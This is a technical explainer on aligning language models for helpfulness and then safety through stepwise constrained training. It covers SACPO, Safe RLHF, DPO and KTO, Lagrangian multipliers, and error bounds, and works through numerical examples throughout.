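# Aligning a language model for helpfulness first and safety second: stepwise constrained training

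## Background: two objectives and a penalty for moving away

Developers build a conversational language model in stages. They train a neural network to predict text (pretraining), adjust it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it on judgements of which answers are better (alignment). Alignment usually aims to make the model both helpful and safe. A helpful model answers requests fully and accurately, and a safe model does not produce harmful content or assist people who want to cause harm.

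Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict. A model that refused every question would be perfectly harmless but useless. The two aims can also conflict on a single question. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness because it follows the instruction better than a refusal does, but the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

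Joint training combines helpfulness and safety in one objective. Stepwise alignment trains the model for one aim and then retrains it for the other, most often helpfulness first and safety second (H→S). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known stepwise method, SACPO, which is based on a proof that joint and stepwise training can produce the same model. The proof uses a score for each aim and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

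### From preferences to a reward

In this theory a language model is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Nobody can write a formula for how good a response is, so developers collect preference pairs, in which a person marks the better of two responses the model produced for the same prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into a numerical reward $r(x,y)$. It assumes that the chance of people preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

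$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Since only the gap matters, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt changes no predicted preference. The data therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the choice of constant does not affect the optimal policy.

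The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to the preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to shift the policy towards responses that score highly. A network fitted in the same way to pairs that people ranked for safety instead of helpfulness gives a safety score $g(x,y)$.

### The penalty and its optimum

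Maximising the reward with no other term goes badly. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and a policy that drifts far from them can find text that scores well and reads badly, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, at first the supervised fine-tuned model:

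$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces. It is called the "reverse" KL divergence because the average is over responses from the new policy, not from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ lets the new policy move far from the reference model.

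This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential factor that grows with the response's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a prompt asks for help with a crime, and the reference model answers in full half the time and refuses half the time. If the reward is 2 for the full answer and 0 for the refusal, the optimal policy answers in full 73% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 88% with $\beta = 1$, and 98% with $\beta = 0.5$.

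The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this for $r$ in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta\log Z(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

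The argument holds for any score $r$, including a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. Wachi and colleagues note that it does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. It does assume that the policy can be any distribution over responses, so a real network can only approximate the optimum. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward.

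### Reaching the optimum without a reward model

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the sum by reading the formula backwards, a step that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still treats as the method's key idea. If the optimal policy is a function of the reward, then the reward is also a function of the optimal policy, namely the expression for $r(x,y)$ in the proof above. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a classification loss on preference pairs that contains only the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model:

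$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(x,y) = \log\big[\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The size of the step depends on how badly the current policy orders the pair, so pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a simpler version without it could make the model degenerate. DPO needs no reward model, no reinforcement learning and no sampling from the model during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, with $\beta = 0.1$ for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation.

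Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, works from single responses with a label of desirable or undesirable, and scores each by the same log-ratio that DPO uses, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, relative to a baseline $\nu$ equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models:

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} w_+\big(1-\sigma(\hat r-\nu)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ w_-\big(1-\sigma(\nu-\hat r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

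At the closed-form optimum, $\hat r$ equals the true reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. KTO's loss comes from a psychological model of how people value gains and losses, so it is less closely connected to that optimum than DPO's loss is. The constants $w_+$ and $w_-$ weight the two labels.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also object that when people disagree about a pair, the optimal DPO policy can favour the response that the minority prefers. Suppose that 60% prefer response A and that $\beta = 1$. The preference data then multiply the odds of A by 1.5, so if the reference model makes B twice as likely as A, B remains more likely. This happens because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, as intended, and a smaller $\beta$ removes the effect in this example (at $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 58). Still, the example shows how much the result depends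 on the reference model, which in the safety step of stepwise alignment is a model that developers have just trained to be helpful.

### Safety as a constraint

With two scores, a natural formulation is to maximise helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety. In the version of Wachi and colleagues, the policy must solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\pi)\ge b$$

where $R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the regularised reward from before, $G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[g]$ is the average safety score of the policy's responses, and $b$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. The word "average" matters. A policy can satisfy the constraint and still give some harmful answers, provided that enough safe ones offset them. Dai and colleagues wrote their constraint at first for every single response, found that reinforcement learning could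 not readily enforce it, and relaxed it to an average with an adjustable margin.

The usual tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) + \lambda\big(G(\pi) - b\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on safety relative to reward. For any fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ over policies is the same KL-regularised problem with $r + \lambda g$ in place of $r$, so the closed form gives the optimal policy. The right multiplier, $\lambda^*$, is the one at which the policy just meets the constraint, or zero if training for reward alone already gives a safe enough model.

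In the crime example, let the safety score be −1 for the full answer and +1 for the refusal, with $\beta = 1$ as before. A policy trained for reward alone gives the full answer 88% of the time and has an average safety score of −0.76. If the developer sets the threshold at $b = 0$, the policy must refuse at least half the time, which requires a multiplier of $\lambda^* = 1$. At $b = 0.5$, it must refuse at least 75% of the time, and $\lambda^*$ rises to about 1.55. At $b = 1$, it must always refuse, which no finite multiplier can achieve.

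The Slater condition excludes that last case. It requires some policy $\bar\pi$ to beat the threshold by a positive margin, so that $G(\bar\pi) \ge b + \xi$ with $\xi > 0$. Wachi and colleagues argue that the condition is easy to satisfy because the policy doesn't have to be helpful. A model that refuses anything potentially unsafe satisfies it, as long as refusals score above $b$. Such a model only has to exist among the possible policies, and no one has to train or deploy it.

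Two results follow. The first, strong duality, is that the constrained problem has the same solution as the unconstrained one with $\lambda$ fixed at $\lambda^*$. The other is an upper limit on the multiplier,

$$0 \le \lambda^* \le \frac{R(\pi^*) - R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

where $\pi^*$ now stands for the solution of the constrained problem. In the example with $b = 0$, the always-refusing policy has a margin of 1 and a regularised reward of −0.69, against 1 for the solution, so the limit is 1.69 and the true value of 1 falls inside it. The limit becomes loose when the cautious policy is barely safer than required, or when it lies so far from the reference model that its KL penalty is very large.

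None of this gives a developer the value of $\lambda^*$. If the developer guesses too low, the model misses the threshold, and if they guess too high, it loses more helpfulness than meeting the threshold requires.

### Joint training with Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, adjusts $\lambda$ while it trains the policy. Crowdworkers rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label every response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers then fit a reward model and a cost model, which outputs a safety cost (the negative of a safety score). Extra terms in the cost model's loss place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which gives the constraint a meaningful threshold. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm alternates between updating the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times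 cost, with the KL penalty in place, and updating $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ while the average cost exceeds the threshold and lowers it once the cost falls below.

Starting from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this procedure, each with new data. The share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. The researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, however, a fixed weight of exactly $\lambda^*$ reaches the same optimum. Seven values is a coarse grid, and a real network may train differently with a fixed weight than with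 a changing one. The experiment therefore supports adjusting $\lambda$ as a practical way to find the balance, but it does not show that fixed weights fail in principle.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. Later theoretical papers address related gaps. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the alternating updates, drops the fitted reward models, and proves convergence to the global optimum at polynomial rates. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims for every policy that runs during training to satisfy all the harmlessness constraints, including the perturbed policies used only to collect feedback. This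 is stricter than the problem that Wachi and colleagues solve, where the constraint applies only to the final model.

### An earlier precedent

The idea of making a model helpful before making it safe predates this theory. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone. They gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, instructed it to criticise and rewrite those answers according to written principles, and used the rewritten answers as training data. This was not a clean H→S sequence, because the fine-tuning started from a pretrained network rather than the helpful model's weights, and it mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful model to preserve helpfulness. The reinforcement learning that followed trained for both aims jointly, using one preference model fitted to 135,296 human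 comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues also found that, on 64 held-out adversarial prompts, the helpful-only model with 52 billion parameters became more harmful as its reinforcement learning went on.

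## Why two steps can give the same model as joint training

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the closed-form optimum of joint training is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,(r(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y))/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)}$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the exponential factor splits into $e^{r/\beta}$ and $e^{\lambda g/\beta}$. Multiplying the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalising gives the model that helpfulness training alone would produce, written $\pi_r$ from here on. Substituting it leaves

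$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)}\;\pi_r(y\mid x)\;e^{\,\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Y(x) = \frac{Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)}{Z_r(x)}$$

Wachi and colleagues state this as Theorem 1 for $\lambda = \lambda^*$, but the algebra holds for any $\lambda \ge 0$. The right-hand side is the closed form again, with $g$ as the score, $\pi_r$ as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ as the penalty. A developer who already has the helpful model can therefore reach the joint optimum by training it for safety alone, with a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ for moving away from it. The reward no longer appears because the helpful model's probabilities already contain all the information about $r$ required for the second step.

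If the developer uses DPO, the safety step has the same loss as the helpfulness step, except that $\pi_r$ replaces the original reference model, $\beta/\lambda$ replaces $\beta$, and the pairs are ranked for safety instead of helpfulness. The term $\log Y(x)$ cancels as $\log Z(x)$ did.

The two routes agree on more than the optimum. Writing out $\log \pi_r$ inside the KL divergence shows that, for every policy $\pi$,

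$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r+\lambda g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_r(x)]\Big)$$

The left side is the objective of the safety step, and the right side is the joint objective, rescaled and shifted by a constant. The two objectives therefore rank all policies in the same order, including policies far from optimal.

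Since $r$ and $g$ enter through separate factors, the two steps can use different prompts, kinds of data and algorithms. Methods that put both scores into a single DPO loss cannot do this. Wachi and colleagues give two examples, multi-objective DPO and constrained DPO, which both need helpfulness and safety data for the same prompts. Multi-objective DPO also needs fitted reward and safety models, and constrained DPO repeats the whole training run each time it updates the multiplier.

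### One prompt worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a harmful full answer, a safe useful answer and a refusal. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are $r = (2, 1, 0)$, their safety scores are $g = (-2, 1, 1)$, and $\beta = \lambda = 1$.

Helpfulness training multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^2$, $e$ and 1, which gives 3.695, 0.815 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 4.710, gives the helpful model. The safety step multiplies the helpful model's probabilities by $e^{-2}$, $e$ and $e$ and divides by the new sum, 0.692. Joint training multiplies the reference probabilities once, by the exponential of the combined score $r+g = (0, 2, 1)$, and divides by the sum once.

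| Model | Harmful full answer | Safe useful answer | Refusal | Average safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | −0.50 |
| Helpfulness training only | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | −1.35 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | 0.54 |
| Joint training | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | 0.54 |
| Safety training only | 0.047 | 0.572 | 0.381 | 0.86 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | 0.54 |

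Helpfulness training lowers the probability of the safe useful answer from 30% to 17%, but it raises the odds of that answer against a refusal from 1.5 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The safety step doesn't change those odds, because the two responses have the same safety score. It only moves probability away from the harmful answer, so the safe useful answer dominates at the end. A model trained for safety alone keeps the original odds and refuses more than twice as often as the two-step model.

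### Several safety scores and the order of the steps

Wachi and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of safety scores $g_1, \dots, g_n$, each with its own threshold and multiplier. Each safety step multiplies the current model by $e^{\lambda_i g_i/\beta}$ and normalises, so a developer could train for helpfulness, then against toxicity, then against bias, with penalties of $\beta$, $\beta/\lambda_1$ and $\beta/\lambda_2$. Their formula ends with an overall normalising constant, which always equals 1 because each step already normalises. In the three-response example, the two steps have normalisers of 4.710 and 0.692, and their product, 3.260, is the normaliser of joint training.

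Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so in theory the order of the two steps doesn't matter. In practice, Wachi and colleagues found that both orders produced broadly comparable models, with clear differences at some settings.

The two steps commute only if each keeps the same penalty in either order, and a developer who tunes each step by its result can easily violate this condition. Suppose the developer trains for safety first and picks the smallest multiplier that brings the average safety score up to a threshold of 0, which is 0.23 when starting from the reference model. Helpfulness training then raises the probability of the harmful answer to 65%. Tuning the safety step by its result works when helpfulness training comes first, because the safety step then produces the final model.

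With several safety scores, the same difficulty returns in either order. A later safety step changes the averages of the earlier scores, so the multipliers must be right jointly even though the steps run one at a time. The Slater condition also becomes harder to meet, because a single policy must beat all the thresholds at once. A model that always refuses can beat the thresholds for several kinds of harm at once, but not if another constraint limits needless refusals. Latham and Moharrami (2026) prove a joint limit on the multipliers for multiple constraints in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. If a policy $\bar\pi$ beats each threshold by a margin $\rho_k$, the sum of the products $\rho_k\lambda_k^*$ is at most the best regularised reward achievable without constraints minus the regularised reward of $\bar\pi$.

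### Starting from a model that someone else aligned

The theorem does not require the developer to have run the first step. Take any aligned model $\pi_a$ that gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and define

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_a(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Putting this reward into the closed form returns $\pi_a$, with a normaliser of 1. So $\pi_a$ is the optimal policy for $\hat r$, however it was trained, and retraining it for safety gives the joint optimum for $\hat r + \lambda g$. For the helpful model in the example, $\hat r = (0.45, -0.55, -1.55)$, which is the true reward with 1.55 subtracted from each entry. Preference data cannot determine such a constant anyway.

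The second step uses only $\pi_a$ and $\beta/\lambda$, so the developer needs neither the original reference model nor its preference data. Wachi and colleagues list this among the practical advantages of their method, because anyone can download strong open models that their makers have already aligned.

The guarantee is limited, though, because the second step preserves whatever reward the first training run actually taught, including any preference for long answers, any earlier safety training and any errors. If the first run trained $\pi_a$ badly for helpfulness, the final model is jointly optimal for a bad reward. The developer also can determine only the ratio of $\hat r$ to $\beta$ from the model, so a value of $\lambda$ has no meaning until $\beta$ is fixed by convention.

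The support condition excludes models that give exactly zero probability to a response the reference model can produce. The corresponding reward would be minus infinity, and no later step could bring the response back. Language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns zero, so in principle the condition holds. But a probability of one in a billion also satisfies it, and a response that rare is lost in practice.

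### What separates stepwise from joint training

Two-step and joint training end at different models when the second step uses the wrong reference model, the penalty is not reverse KL, or the first step does not reach its optimum.

The reference model in the second step must be the output of the first. If the developer computes the safety loss against the original reference model, the optimum is the safety-only policy (0.047, 0.572, 0.381). This holds even if training starts from the helpful model's weights, because the optimum depends on the reference model in the loss, not on the starting weights. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so some helpfulness would probably survive, but the objective does nothing to preserve it.

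For two steps to give the same model as joint training, the penalty must be the reverse KL divergence. Wachi and colleagues point out that their derivation uses $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, and exponentials are the only continuous functions, apart from the zero function, that turn every sum into a product. Other penalties also have closed-form optima. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) derives them for a family called $f$-divergences and builds versions of DPO on them, although the normaliser no longer cancels by itself. So a developer can run each step with another divergence, but the steps won't combine in the same way.

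The Pearson chi-squared divergence shows how they fail to combine. It averages the squared relative change in probability, $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$, over the reference model's responses. From the general formula of Latham and Moharrami, provided that no probability comes out negative, the optimum for a score $r$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[1 + \frac{r(x,y)-\bar r(x)}{2\beta}\right]$$

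where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the reference model. The combined score $r+\lambda g$ adds up inside the bracket. Two separate steps instead multiply two brackets, which leaves a cross term, $\lambda(r-\bar r)(g-\bar g)/4\beta^2$, that joint training does not have. The first step also changes the average of the other score, by an amount proportional to the covariance of $r$ and $g$ under the reference model, so when the scores are correlated the result generally depends on the order as well. In the three-response example the covariance is −1.05, and with $\beta = \lambda = 1$ the three routes end in three places.

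| Route | Reverse KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | (0.153, 0.680, 0.167) | (0.300, 0.480, 0.220) |
| Helpfulness, then safety | (0.153, 0.680, 0.167) | (0.346, 0.513, 0.141) |
| Safety, then helpfulness | (0.153, 0.680, 0.167) | (0.202, 0.584, 0.214) |

With uncorrelated scores the two orders would agree with each other, but the cross term would still separate both from joint training.

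The gap closes when the penalty is large. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) shows that the chi-squared solution is the first-order approximation of the KL solution in that limit. At $\beta = 10$ the three chi-squared routes agree to within a tenth of a percentage point, but with a penalty this large, training hardly changes the model. The joint optimum there is (0.480, 0.318, 0.202).

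A small penalty causes a different problem because the formula then sets negative values to zero. At $\beta = 0.5$, a chi-squared safety step that runs first removes the harmful answer completely, and later helpfulness training cannot restore it. Joint training at the same penalty leaves the answer with a 10% probability. Some developers might prefer permanent removal, but it doesn't solve the problem they set out to solve.

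A network with a fixed architecture can only approximate the closed-form optimum. By the identity above, if $\pi_r$ is the exact optimum of helpfulness training, joint training and the safety step rank all policies in the same order. They therefore lead to the same best network, even if no network can express the final optimum. If the first step doesn't reach its exact optimum, its output is optimal for the implicit reward $\hat r$ instead of $r$, and the second step carries this error forward.

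To see the effect, suppose a network can only multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{t\,r}$ and normalise, where $t$ is its single adjustable parameter. Helpfulness training reaches its exact optimum at $t=1$. The safety step then moves to $t=-0.49$, where the harmful answer has a probability of 33%, and joint training of the same network ends at the same point. In the reverse order, the network cannot express the safety-only model, so the first step ends at the closest approximation, $t=-1.16$. Helpfulness training then adds 1 to $t$, and the harmful answer ends at 44%. A real network is far more flexible, but the order still matters when the network can express one intermediate model better than the other. DPO adds a further discrepancy, because a limited network that minimises its classification loss does not necessarily maximise the regularised objective.

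The network's limits also undermine the theory of the multiplier. Strong duality relies on the set of policies being convex, which means that any mixture of two policies is also a policy, but a mixture of two networks' output distributions may be one that no network of that architecture can produce. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measure the resulting gap between the best value over all distributions and the value that Lagrangian training can reach by adjusting the network's parameters. They also bound how far a policy trained with a near-optimal multiplier can fall short on the objective and the constraints. They conclude that this training can find an optimal constrained policy "up to an LLM parametrization gap".

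In their account, methods that solve for the multiplier once and then train do not reach the optimum in parameter space, and methods that update the policy and the multiplier together often fail to converge. Their own method alternates between training the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$. This loses much of the computational savings that make stepwise training attractive. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) stays closer to the stepwise idea. It takes reward information from a model already trained for helpfulness with DPO and uses it in a constrained DPO objective. Its guarantees do not extend to policies defined by network parameters, because the problem can then be non-convex, and it leaves that extension to future work.

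### Choosing the multiplier

With the same $\lambda$, stepwise and joint training give the same model, but that model solves the constrained problem only if $\lambda = \lambda^*$. In the example, a threshold of $b = 0$ limits the harmful answer to a probability of at most one third, which requires $\lambda^* \approx 0.66$ and gives the policy (0.333, 0.535, 0.131). With $\lambda = 1$, the harmful answer falls to 15%, but the regularised reward drops from 1.08 to 0.64. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the harmful answer rises to 45% and the model misses the threshold.

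The closed form makes $\lambda^*$ computable in principle before any training. For each $\lambda$, the best value of the Lagrangian is the dual function

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)\big] - \lambda b$$

and $\lambda^*$ is the value that minimises it. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) derives this function explicitly, proves that it is convex, and uses it to choose the multiplier first and train the policy afterwards. Latham and Moharrami show that its slope at $\lambda$ is the average safety score of the corresponding optimal policy minus the threshold, and that its curvature is the variance of the safety score under that policy divided by $\beta$. In the example the slope is −1.35 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.54 at $\lambda = 1$, so the minimum lies between them, and repeatedly halving the interval finds 0.66.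 The curvature there is 2, so an error of 0.1 in $\lambda$ changes the average safety score by about 0.2.

Latham and Moharrami tried a search of this kind on about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset from the Safe RLHF work. They reversed the usual roles, maximising safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. The policy chose between only two recorded responses for each prompt, so they could compute the closed form exactly. The search cut the estimated shortfall in helpfulness from 0.239 to 0.0006, and the policy met the threshold on the test prompts. The same fitted models supplied the scores for both the search and the evaluation, so this is evidence that the search works but not evidence about the quality of the answers.

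The dual function is harder to estimate for open-ended text. $Z$ is an average of $e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising the combined score $r+\lambda g$ by 1 multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so a few rare samples can dominate the estimate.

The value of $\lambda^*$ depends on the penalty and on where the safety score places its zero, as well as on how strict the developer wants to be. In the example, the same threshold needs $\lambda^* = 0.66$ at $\beta = 1$ but 0.37 at $\beta = 0.1$. Latham and Moharrami point out that preference pairs do not determine the zero. If every safety score in the example rose by 1, a threshold of 0 would allow the harmful answer two thirds of the time, and $\lambda^*$ would fall to 0.20. A developer can calibrate the zero, as Dai and colleagues did with labels of safe and unsafe. Alternatively,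 the developer can require an improvement over the reference model's average, as Latham and Moharrami describe. Such shifts do not affect this requirement, but it is a different constraint. A safety step that runs DPO on pairs alone has no calibrated zero, so the threshold $b$ has no direct counterpart in its training.

Wachi and colleagues also warn of the "scalarization fallacy", the mistaken assumption that a fixed weight always solves a constrained problem. A fixed weight works here because of the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy for a given $\lambda$ always picks the response with the highest combined score. In the example, that response is the harmful answer for any $\lambda$ below one third and the safe useful answer for any $\lambda$ above it. But the solution to the constrained problem with $b=0$ gives the harmful answer one third of the time and the safe useful answer otherwise.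 At $\lambda = 1/3$ the two responses tie, so every mixture of them is equally good and the weight does not determine the right one. When $\beta$ is positive, each $\lambda$ has a unique optimal policy, which changes smoothly with $\lambda$.

### Responses that the data do not cover

Suppose the safety data for the example compare only harmful full answers with refusals, and the network learns that all detailed answers are unsafe. It then scores the safe useful answer at −2 instead of 1. Both routes still end at (0.433, 0.096, 0.471), but the harmful answer is now nearly three times as likely as it should be, because the mistake has shifted probability away from the safe useful answer. With DPO, the two routes may also end at different models, since the loss does not constrain responses that are missing from the data, and the probabilities the network gives them depend on how it generalises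 from its starting weights.

The KL penalty gives little protection against such mistakes, according to Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They measure how well data from the reference model cover a policy by its coverage coefficient,

$$\mathcal{C}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is 1 for the reference model itself and large for a policy that favours responses the reference model rarely gives. The KL divergence takes the logarithm of this ratio before averaging, and the logarithm grows very slowly. Consider a policy that always gives a response to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million. Its KL divergence is only 13.8, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 1.4, and a score that overrates the response by a little more than that is enough to pay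 for it. At a second-step penalty of 0.01, which Wachi and colleagues used for one of their models, the price falls to 0.14. A chi-squared penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ would charge about 100,000.

For this reason Huang and colleagues replace the logarithm in DPO with a function that combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. They prove that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. Methods that do not allow for uncertainty in the reward generally need data that cover every policy the network could represent. Stepwise alignment therefore faces a trade-off, because the KL penalty makes two steps equivalent to joint training but protects only weakly against errors in the scores, while the chi-squared penalty protects better but breaks that equivalence.

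Latham and Moharrami assume that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, and note that this is not enough for good statistical coverage. The safety step needs data that covers the responses the finished model is likely to give. If other models wrote the responses in the safety data, it may contain few examples of how the newly helpful model answers a dangerous request.

### How large the error can be

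Wachi and colleagues bound the combined effect of imperfect scores and a wrong multiplier. They assume that $r$ and $g$ are linear functions of known features of the prompt and response, with weights of length at most $B$. For each response they compute an uncertainty, $\mathcal{U}_r$ for the reward and $\mathcal{U}_g$ for the safety score, which is large when the training data contain few responses with similar features. With high probability the error in each score is at most $\alpha$ times its uncertainty, where $\alpha$ is a constant. If the developer uses the estimate $\hat\lambda$, the total error for a response is at most $\Gamma(\lambda^*)$, where

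$$\Gamma(c) = \alpha\,(\mathcal{U}_r + c\,\mathcal{U}_g) + |c-\hat\lambda|\,B$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the exact optimum for the estimated scores. Theorem 2 bounds its loss of regularised reward:

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) \le -\lambda^* b + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\Gamma(0)\,e^{2\Gamma(\lambda^*)/\beta}\Big] + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[e^{\Gamma(\lambda^*)/\beta}\Big]$$

Theorem 3 bounds its shortfall in safety, provided that $\hat\pi$ meets the threshold according to the estimated safety score:

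$$\max\{0,\; b - G(\hat\pi)\} \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\mathcal{U}_g\,e^{2\Gamma(\lambda^*)/\beta}\Big]$$

The exponential factor makes both bounds loose when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the data determine both scores in the example to within 0.1 for every response, and the multiplier is exactly right. The worst possible safety shortfall is 2. Theorem 3 limits it to 0.14 at $\beta = 1$, but only to 1.56 at $\beta = 0.1$, the value Wachi and colleagues used for helpfulness training when it came first. If the multiplier is also off by 0.1, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 2$, the factor rises to about 850 and the limit to 85, far above the worst possible shortfall. The safety bound does shrink to zero as the uncertainty about the safety score vanishes.

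The term $\Gamma(0)$ in Theorem 2 contains $\hat\lambda B$, so even with perfect scores and the correct multiplier, the bound is $\lambda^*(B-b)$, even though the true loss is then zero. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, $b = 0$ and $B = 2$, the bound is 1.32, which is more than the solution's regularised reward of 1.08. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that more data will bring the model close to the best one.

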